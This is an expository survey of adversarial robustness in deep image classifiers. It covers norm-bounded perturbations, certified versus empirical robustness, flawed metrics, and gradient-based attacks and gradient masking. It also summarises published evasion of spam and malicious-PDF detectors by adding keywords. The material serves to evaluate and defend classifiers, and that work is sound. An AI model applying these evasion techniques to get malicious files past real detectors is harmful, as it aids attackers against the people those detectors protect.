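# Measuring and training the robustness of deep networks: empirical tests and certified guarantees

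## Background: classifiers, small perturbations and how they are measured

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and often label new pictures of the same kind with high accuracy. But even when a network is accurate, a carefully chosen change to the picture, too small for a person to notice, can usually switch the label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A network is robust at a picture if no change up to a stated size makes it answer wrongly.

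Robustness in this sense is hard to establish because nobody can try every change. A small colour image has 3,072 brightness values, and letting each of them move by up to eight steps in either direction gives up to 17^3072 variants. Researchers therefore rely on attacks and certificates. An attack is a search for a harmful change. If it finds one, the network is not robust at that picture, but if it fails, a better search might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change within the stated size is harmful. Certificates are much harder to get, and for most networks, attacks fail on many more pictures than anyone can certify.

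### What a classifier computes

The network receives a picture as a list of numbers, the input vector x. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels gives 784 numbers, and a colour image gives three per pixel (red, green and blue). Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Robustness researchers divide these values by 255, so they run from 0 to 1 and one brightness step is 1/255. A change of 8/255 is therefore eight brightness steps.

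The network passes this vector through a series of layers. In the standard definition, which Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, also use, each layer multiplies the incoming vector z by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a simple function to every entry of the result:

z_next = ReLU(Wz + b), where ReLU(t) = max(0, t).

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without it, the stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its output is an exact linear function of the input as long as the same units stay positive, and the function changes to a different linear one when some unit crosses zero.

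The last layer has no ReLU. It produces one score per class, called a logit, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so the prediction is correct when the margin is positive. If a picture of a cat gets logits of 2.0 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and −1.0 for "frog", the margin is 1.5. A perturbation (any change added to the input) causes an error if it makes the margin negative, by lowering the cat logit, raising the dog logit, or both.

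Training needs a number that measures how bad an answer is, and this number is the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write in terms of differences between logits:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(f_i − f_y)),

where f_y is the logit of the correct class and the sum runs over all the other classes. For the cat picture this gives log(1 + e^−1.5 + e^−3) ≈ 0.24. The same quantity is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to "cat", here about 79%, and papers often report that probability as the network's confidence. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing. Only the differences matter, which is why so much of the work on robustness is about margins.

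The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number that can vary. The tutorial *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) describes training as repeatedly computing the gradient with respect to the weights and constants and moving them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation, with the weights held fixed and the pixels free to vary, shows whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. An attacker can use this to change the pixels so that the loss rises.

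### The discovery of adversarial examples

People were misleading classifiers on purpose well before deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter and still leave it readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to do the same to nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Their main target detected malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them risks corrupting the file. Adding five to ten was almost always enough to get past a linear support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. An attacker without access to the detector could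 train a substitute on only 100 files, attack that, and do nearly as well.

The neural networks in this experiment at first looked much harder to fool, partly because the attack failed to find changes that would have fooled them. Their output was almost flat around most of the malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no useful direction. The attack worked far better when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones.

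Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the weakness in deep image classifiers. They computed barely visible perturbations for photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled correctly. AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich". They also tested small networks that misread about 1.5% of handwritten digits in ordinary testing. Perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 100%.

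The best-known example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network, GoogLeNet, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that raised the loss. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of the reprinted images in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. The two pictures look the same to a person. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the perturbation is too small for an ordinary 8-bit PNG file to store.

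Goodfellow and colleagues use a single linear unit, which computes the weighted sum w·x, to explain why such a tiny change can matter. Suppose an attacker may move each of n inputs by at most ε. The attacker changes the sum most by moving every input by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sum then changes by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays fixed. With 3,072 inputs, weights of average magnitude 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the sum shifts by about 0.96, although each input contributes only about 0.0003 on average.

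Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that ReLU networks behave linearly enough over short distances for the same thing to happen. The panda example is decent evidence for this, since the attack used only a linear approximation. A purely linear classifier fails just as badly. One that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by 0.25, so the weakness does not require depth or complicated curvature. It is less clear whether linearity accounts for all of the weakness in deep networks. The linear explanation predicts that different networks will make the same mistakes on the same perturbed images, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tested this, it accounted for many of the mistakes but not all.

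Ordinary testing reveals none of this. Test accuracy is an average over pictures from the same source as the training pictures, and such pictures practically never contain a pattern that lines up with the network's gradient across thousands of pixels. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable and yet lie close to almost every test input, much as a rational number lies close to every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea that these examples are scattered points, because they found broad, continuous regions of wrong answers when they moved an image along the gradient direction. On either account, even a very large test set can miss the problem. Accuracy can also mislead someone choosing between two classifiers. Biggio and Roli sketch a hypothetical pair in which the classifier that is more accurate on unaltered inputs loses accuracy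 faster as the attack gets stronger.

### Norms, norm balls and threat models

To say that a perturbation is small, one needs a way to measure it. Write δ for the list of changes to the n input values. Two measures dominate the literature:

- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single value.
- The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the Euclidean length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

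The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. If an input had only two values, the ℓ∞ ball would be a square and the ℓ2 ball a circle. Most results for images use the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The PDF attack used the ℓ1 norm, which in that case is the total number of added keywords.

A norm ball is usually part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. In most work on robustness, the goal is any wrong label, and the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. Only capability remains to be specified, so "threat model" often just means the set of allowed perturbations. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use the term this way in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust networks. They add that the set should be small enough that the true label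 stays the same throughout. Otherwise, a network that gave the same answer everywhere in the set would sometimes be wrong. They also call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, since a picture can shift, rotate or change colour without changing its meaning, and such changes can fall well outside a small ball.

Four test sets recur in this literature. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version with 200. Research on training networks for certificates mostly uses the smaller sets. For example, *CTBENCH* (2024), a software library and benchmark for such training, covers MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The ℓ∞ radii below are the ones Melis and colleagues use for these three sets and the ones Croce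 and colleagues use for ImageNet.

| Test set | Image size | Input values (n) | Usual ℓ∞ radius | Smallest ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 2.8 and 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 0.43 and 1.74 |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 1/255 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet | often 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

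The MNIST radii are far larger than the others because each pixel in an MNIST image is roughly either black or white, so a person can still read the digit after a change that would visibly spoil a photograph. For ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues use a radius of 0.5, and much of the work on certificates uses 36/255, or about 0.14.

Radii in different norms are not interchangeable, even when they look alike. For any perturbation of n values,

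‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are equal when only one value changes. They differ most, by a factor of √n, when every value changes by the same amount. For CIFAR-10 this factor is √3072 ≈ 55.4. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, so an ℓ2 ball needs at least that radius to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 has a radius of 36/255 ÷ 55.4 ≈ 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness step.

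Yet the same ℓ2 ball lets a single value move by 36 steps, which the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 does not allow, so neither ball contains the other. A proof of robustness at ℓ2 radius 36/255 therefore does not establish robustness at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, even though 36 is larger than 8, and the reverse does not hold either. An ℓ2 ball would need a radius about twelve times as large to contain the whole ℓ∞ ball.

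### Random noise and natural corruptions

A perturbation's effect depends heavily on its direction, which a norm does not measure. Suppose every input to the earlier linear unit, with its 3,072 weights of equal magnitude 0.01, moves by 8/255, but a coin toss decides each sign. This noise is exactly as large as the worst-case perturbation by either norm, but most of its effects cancel. The sum changes by zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.017, compared with a change of 0.96 in the worst case. The ratio between these two figures is again √n, about 55.

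As the arithmetic suggests, networks withstand random noise much more easily than adversarial perturbations. Random noise of size 0.1 per pixel barely affected the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues, although smaller adversarial perturbations made them fail completely. Training on noisy images does little to help against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit networks on randomly perturbed images, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

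Natural corruptions are changes to images that nobody intends as harmful, such as snow or the blur from a moving camera. The standard test set is ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) describes it as 75 corruptions of the ImageNet validation images, in four categories: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), lists 15 types at five severities each. People can usually see these corruptions, and a strong blur changes the pixels along a sharp edge by much more than 8/255.

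Croce and colleagues compute the score as plain accuracy on the corrupted images, averaged over corruption types and severities, with no attacker involved. Anyone can calculate it exactly by running the network on a finite list of images. A norm ball, by contrast, contains too many points to check this way, and a single misclassified point anywhere inside it counts as a failure.

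## The robustness radius and the measures built on it

The robustness radius of an input x, written r*(x), is the distance from x to the nearest input that the network puts in another class:

r*(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ with F(x′) ≠ F(x),

where F(x) is the label the network gives to x. The value depends on the norm. If a tie between two logits counts as an error, the radius of a correctly labelled input is the distance to the nearest point where the margin is zero or negative.

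The robustness radius goes by several names. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call it the minimum adversarial distortion. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, call it the margin in the input space, to distinguish it from the margin between logits. The two margins are easy to confuse, but multiplying every logit by ten makes the logit margin ten times as large and leaves the radius unchanged, because the predicted labels stay the same.

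### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two classes, A and B:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

The logit of A is 1 + h2 and the logit of B is h1. Inputs may be any real numbers, including negative ones. When A is the correct class, the margin is

m = 1 − h1 + h2.

At the input (0.5, 0) both units equal 0.5, so m = 1 and the network is right.

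Locating all the errors gives the exact radius. An error needs m ≤ 0, which means h1 ≥ 1 + h2. Since h2 is never negative, this requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Since h2 is also never smaller than x1 − x2, it requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1 + x1 − x2, which simplifies to x2 ≥ 0.5. Every point that meets both conditions is an error. Starting from (0.5, 0), x2 has to rise by at least 0.5, so no smaller perturbation can cause an error. Raising x2 by exactly 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), where h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and m = 0. The ℓ∞ radius is therefore 0.5, and so is the ℓ2 radius, because this perturbation changes only one value.

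The same two conditions give the radius of every other input that the network correctly puts in class A. The cheapest ℓ∞ perturbation raises both values by the same amount, so

r* = max(0.5 − x2, (1 − x1 − x2)/2).

Here are five inputs whose correct class is A:

| Input | Margin | ℓ∞ radius | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
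| (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| (0.5, 0.75) | −0.25 | wrong label | – |

Two of these inputs have a margin of 1, but one's radius is twice the other's. The last column estimates the radius by dividing the margin by the size of the margin's gradient at x (for ℓ∞ perturbations, the sum of the absolute slopes). Brooks and colleagues describe this shortcut, and some training methods use it because it needs only gradients at x. The estimate is exact if the network stays linear between x and the nearest error. At (−1, 0) both units are off, so the gradient is zero and the estimate is infinite, although an error lies at distance 1.

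Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and whose radius exceeds ε. If the five inputs were a test set, robust accuracy would be 80% for ε below 0.25, 60% from 0.25 up to 0.5, 40% from 0.5 up to 1, and zero from 1 onwards. Plotting robust accuracy against ε shows how the radii of the correctly labelled inputs are distributed. A published figure such as "robust accuracy at 8/255" is one point on this curve.

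### The ordering of the bounds

For a network of useful size nobody knows r*(x), but it is possible to close in on it from both sides. An attack that finds an error at distance d proves that r*(x) is at most d. A certificate for distance c proves that r*(x) is at least c. So for every input,

certified radius ≤ r*(x) ≤ distance of any error found,

and for a given network, test set, norm and ε,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

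The second line follows from the first because a correctly labelled input with a valid certificate at ε is robust at ε, and a robust input withstands every attack confined to the norm ball. Li and colleagues describe attacks and verification as approaching the same goal, attacks by over-estimating robustness and verification by under-estimating it. Certificates based on random noise satisfy the ordering only with high probability, because their proofs allow a small chance of error.

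Both gaps can occur at (0.5, 0). An attack that raises x2 in steps of 0.2 would fail at 0.2 and 0.4 and find its first error at 0.6. At ε = 0.55 this attack finds no error inside the ball, so the input counts toward empirical robust accuracy although it is not robust. A weaker attack, which lowers x1 by as much as it raises x2, never succeeds at any distance, because x1 + x2 stays at 0.5. The other gap occurs if a verifier can prove safety only up to 0.25. At ε = 0.3 the input is then robust but does not count toward certified accuracy.

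### Why the exact radius is hard to compute

Each ReLU is either on or off, so n ReLUs can give up to 2^n patterns. Within each pattern the network is linear, and finding the nearest error is a routine calculation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. Checking every pattern separately in one of these networks could take about 2 × 10^90 calculations.

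Katz and colleagues also showed that a cleverer method is unlikely to be fast in every case. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Solutions are therefore quick to check, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and asks for values that make every clause true. The network gets one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. For a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3, one ReLU computes

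max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 0 if at least one entry is true and 1 if all three are false.

Fractional inputs must be ruled out, because three entries of 1/3 also give 0. Katz and colleagues add extra ReLUs to do this, but their published construction still allows an input of 0.5. Adding x − max(0, 2x − 1) for every variable fixes the problem, because this term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between.

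Let the margin be the sum of all these terms. When the inputs are between 0 and 1, the margin is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. The inputs between 0 and 1 form the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, …, 0.5), and the margin is positive at that center. So the network has an error in the ball if and only if the puzzle has a solution, and a fast exact test of robustness could solve 3-SAT quickly. The other half of the NP-completeness proof, which shows that solutions are quick to check, also had a gap. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies the missing limit on how long a solution takes to write down.

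Computing the radius remains hard even when an approximation is enough. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true ℓ1 radius for a network of n neurons. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) finds the problem hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a few small weights per unit. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) extends the hardness to networks with random noise in their weights.

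Not every network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of their 300-ReLU networks because their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. Training can also make a network easier to verify.

### Mean attack distance

Researchers often summarise a network's robustness by attacking a set of test images and averaging the distances at which the attack succeeds. Each distance is an upper bound on that image's robustness radius, so the average distance is an upper bound on the average radius, and it may depend as much on the attack as on the network. Weng and colleagues ran two attacks on the same seven-layer MNIST network, and both eventually succeeded on every image. The mean ℓ2 distance was 1.50 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 4.44 for the iterative fast gradient sign method. In the ℓ∞ norm, Carlini and Wagner's attack had the larger mean, 0.455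 compared with 0.288.

The choice of attack can change which network looks more robust. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed slightly larger ℓ∞ changes for a convolutional network with capped ReLUs (0.019) than for a network with a single hidden layer (0.018). The sign method reversed the order, needing 0.013 for the convolutional network and 0.016 for the other. These gaps are small, but researchers do rank defences on small differences.

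Averaging the radii could hide differences in robustness even if every distance were exact. Suppose one network has radii of 0.5 and 0.5 on two images, and another has 0.01 and 0.99. Their means are equal, but at ε = 8/255, about 0.03, the first network is robust on both images and the second on only one.

### Average certified radius and the constant classifier

The average certified radius (ACR) averages proved lower bounds on the robustness radius instead of attack distances, and counts a misclassified input as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. Researchers use it mainly for randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over N noisy copies and certifies a larger radius when the vote is more one-sided.

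A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is a good test for any such measure. No perturbation changes its answer, so its radius is infinite at every input. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its clean accuracy is 10%, and so is its robust accuracy at every ε. The accuracy curve therefore shows that the classifier is useless, but its average radius is infinite even if misclassified inputs are counted as zero.

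Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the ACR of a constant classifier can be made as large as one likes by taking more noisy copies. With finitely many copies even a unanimous vote gives a finite radius, but that radius keeps growing with N. They compare a constant classifier with one that gets 90% of the votes right on every input, using two equally common classes and noise of standard deviation 1:

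| Noisy copies (N) | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% of votes right everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The second classifier labels everything correctly, but it has the higher ACR only in the middle row. Beyond 200 copies, its ACR is always lower than the constant classifier's. Its ACR cannot exceed about 1.28, whereas the constant classifier reaches about 1.9 at the usual setting of 100,000 copies.

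This happens because the certified radius grows steeply when the vote is nearly unanimous. Raising the share of correct votes from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much radius as raising it from zero to 76%. A training method can therefore increase ACR by doing better on easy images and worse on hard ones. To show this, Sun and colleagues built a method that discards hard training images. On CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, it reached an ACR of 0.760, compared with 0.562 for ordinary training on noisy images. Accuracy at radius zero fell from 68.7% to 59.3%, while certified accuracy at radius 1.75 rose from 4.8% to 23.0%.

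Whether that is an improvement depends on which radius matters to the user, so a single average cannot show it. Of ten papers on smoothing that adapted the model and claimed the best results to date, seven based the claim on ACR alone. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius or, if the number of copies varies, the distribution of the vote shares, and either would reveal the constant classifier.

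Single certificates have a related problem, which Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*, a critique of certified robustness. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of label but does not show whether the present label is right. The small network gives the input (0.5, 0.75) the wrong label, with a radius of 0.125, so this input could receive a valid certificate despite the error. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by checking predictions against the correct labels of test inputs, but inputs to a system in use generally do not come with correct labels.

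### CLEVER: an estimate in place of a bound

Weng and colleagues wanted a score that did not depend on a particular attack and worked on ImageNet networks, which were far too large to verify exactly. They started from a valid lower bound on the robustness radius: the margin at x divided by its local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the margin anywhere in a ball around x. That slope is hard to find, so CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates it from random samples.

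The procedure draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5, computes the size of the margin's gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, and takes the fitted limit as the steepest slope. The score is the margin divided by this slope, capped at the ball's radius.

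In the small network at (0.5, 0), the gradient's size for ℓ∞ perturbations is 2 wherever at least one unit is on and 0 elsewhere, so the score is 1/2, the exact radius. On ImageNet networks the results were mixed. A score cannot be a lower bound on the radius if it is larger than the distance to an error already found. Scores exceeded this distance on at most 4% of images for MobileNet and ResNet-50, but on up to 25% for Inception-v3, although usually by a small amount.

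Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a layer that rounds every input value up to the next multiple of 1/255. The resulting function is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so the gradient at random samples is practically always zero. In the small network, CLEVER would then return its cap of 5, while the true radius would be 127/255, or about 0.498. Replacing the jumps with very short, steep ramps makes the Lipschitz constant finite but causes the same failure. This is gradient masking, in which gradients carry no useful information about nearby errors, and it misleads many attacks too.

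Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for designers, who know about any rounding layer and can treat its slope as 1 when they compute gradients. They tried this on an ImageNet network with a layer that cut each colour value to three bits. For randomly chosen target classes, the mean score went from 0.356 to 0.262, so the masking no longer inflated it. This solves the staircase problem only because the designer knows where the staircase is. Goodfellow's wider complaint was that CLEVER gives no warning when numerical effects hide the gradient. The score also remains an estimate, so it cannot take the place of a certified radius in the ordering.

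### Probabilistic robustness: tolerating rare failures

The radius depends only on the nearest error, not on how common errors are. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, consider this uninformative for many uses and instead measure the probability that a random perturbation causes an error. In the small network, a uniformly random perturbation from the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.6 around (0.5, 0) causes an error with probability 4.5%. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose a tolerance ρ and accept an input if at most that share of perturbations causes an error. With ρ = 5%, (0.5, 0) passes at a perturbation radius of 0.6, although its robustness radius is 0.5. With ρ = 1%, it passes only up to about 0.52.

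Plain sampling cannot measure very small probabilities, so Webb and colleagues proceed in stages. They draw random perturbations, keep the 10% that come closest to causing an error, make new variations of those, and repeat. Six stages reach events with a probability of about one in a million. They tested 500 properties of a small collision-detection network and found a counterexample for all 172 that had one, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest counterexamples, even with ten billion samples for each.

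Robey and colleagues train networks to meet their relaxed standard. They argue that worst-case training sacrifices accuracy to guard against a tiny share of perturbations. On CIFAR-10, their method beat the alternatives by six percentage points when networks had to withstand 99% of the perturbations in the ℓ∞ ball. The standard makes sense for sensor noise, because nobody chooses the perturbation.

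This measure can fail completely against an attacker. Suppose the linear unit from the previous section has 3,072 weights of magnitude 0.01 and a margin of 0.5. An attacker who moves every input in the worst direction can cause an error by changing each one by little more than 4/255. A random perturbation from the ball of radius 8/255, nearly twice that size, causes an error with probability below 10^−170. In their MNIST experiments, Webb and colleagues treated any probability below e^−250, about 10^−109, as zero, so by that rule this unit would count as having no errors. They acknowledge that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

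## Empirical robustness: what attacks measure

To measure empirical robust accuracy, a researcher attacks each test image inside the norm ball and counts the correctly labelled images on which every attack fails. Many papers call the result "robust accuracy". According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Madry and colleagues popularised that term for accuracy under one attack, projected gradient descent. A stronger attack can lower this figure but not raise it, so its meaning depends on how strong the attacks were.

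### Searching with gradients

The gradient-sign method, which produced the panda example, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Each input value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss, or does not change if its gradient is zero.

At (0.5, 0), both units of the small network from the previous section are on, so the margin is 1 − (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 1 − 2x2. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^−m), which rises as the margin m falls, so the attack raises x2 and leaves x1 unchanged. This moves the input to (0.5, ε), where the margin is 1 − 2ε for any ε up to 0.5. The first error appears at ε = 0.5, which equals the robustness radius.

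One step is enough there because the network is linear all the way to the nearest error. This isn't true from (0.1, 0), and one step fails. The radius is again 0.5, but with ε = 0.6 the attack goes to (0.1, 0.6), where the margin is still 0.3. Once x2 passes 0.1, the second unit switches off, and raising x1 would then lower the margin too. The attack leaves x1 unchanged because it computes the gradient only once, at the starting point.

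Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes a new gradient after every small step:

x_next = Proj(x_now + α · sign(∇L(x_now, y))).

The step size is α, and Proj moves any value that has left the norm ball back to the nearest allowed value. From (0.1, 0), four steps of 0.15 lead to (0.1, 0.15), (0.25, 0.3), (0.4, 0.45) and (0.55, 0.6). The margin at the last point is −0.15, so PGD finds the error that the single step missed. Researchers usually run PGD from several random points in the ball. An image counts as robust only if no run finds an error. Most adversarial training also uses PGD to generate its perturbed images.

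Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest harmful perturbation instead of searching a ball of fixed size. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write it as

maximise L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖,

with a binary search over λ, the price of distance. Carlini and Wagner's usual choice of L is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Suppose L stops growing once the margin reaches zero, so that going past the first error gains nothing. At (0.5, 0) each unit of ℓ2 distance lowers the margin by at most 2. If λ is above 2, the best point is therefore the original input, and if λ is below 2, it is (0.5, 0.5), the nearest error. On a real network the search may settle on an error farther away.

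### Gradient masking

All of these attacks need gradients that lead towards an error. Gradient masking removes such gradients even when errors are nearby, and it can also make CLEVER overestimate the radius.

The small network masks its gradient at (−1, 0), which lies in a flat region where both units are off and the gradient is zero. The true radius there is 1, but the gradient-sign method returns the original input at every ε, even ε = 100, and so does PGD if it starts at that point. Attacks can also fail where the gradient is nonzero. At (0, −0.5), where the radius is also 1, only the second unit is on. Following the gradient lowers x1 and raises x2 by equal amounts, so x1 + x2 stays at −0.5, the first unit never switches on, and the search ends in the same flat region.

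Random restarts help because some starting points lie off the flat region. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.2 around (−1, 0), about 17% of random starts activate the first unit, and PGD reaches an error from each of them. Twenty restarts therefore find an error about 98% of the time.

Random sampling, which needs no gradients, would also work here. About 1.4% of the points in the same ball are errors, so 500 samples would almost certainly include one. With thousands of pixels, random sampling would almost never find an error, as in the earlier example of the linear unit, so practical gradient-free attacks try random changes and keep those that bring the scores closer to an error. These are called "black-box" attacks because they use only the outputs they get by querying the network. PGD uses the network's weights, which makes it a "white-box" attack.

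Floating-point rounding can also mask gradients. Multiplying both logits of the small network by 1,000 leaves every radius unchanged but raises the margin at (0.5, 0) to 1,000. The slope of the loss there then contains a factor of about 10^−434, which the computer rounds to zero, so the gradient-sign method fails at a point where it used to be exact. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients for the same reason in networks trained on voting data.

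Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list symptoms that should make a researcher suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising ε does not raise the attack's success rate.

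The input (−1, 0) shows at least the last three. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not catch every case.

### Defences that failed under adaptive attack

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had chosen.

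Athalye and colleagues used a different remedy for each cause of gradient masking. Some defences contained a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Against these, the attack runs the network unchanged to get its output, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it. Against these, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). For defences that ran a long optimisation on every input, they either rewrote the problem in variables that avoided differentiating through the optimisation or used BPDA again.

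One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Its creators reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and BPDA reduced this to zero. When the defence was combined with adversarial training, its accuracy under the new attack was 30%, down from an apparent 80%. Athalye and colleagues list 47% for adversarial training alone, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. Another defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet pictures. EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, although its creators had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy claimed for either.

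An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using everything known about it. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included some adaptive evaluation. To test whether these evaluations were reliable, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and circumvented all thirteen. This shows that peer review and a reported adaptive attack were not enough to establish robustness. They did not pick the defences by outcome, but the sample was not random, so the result does not show what share of all defences would fail.

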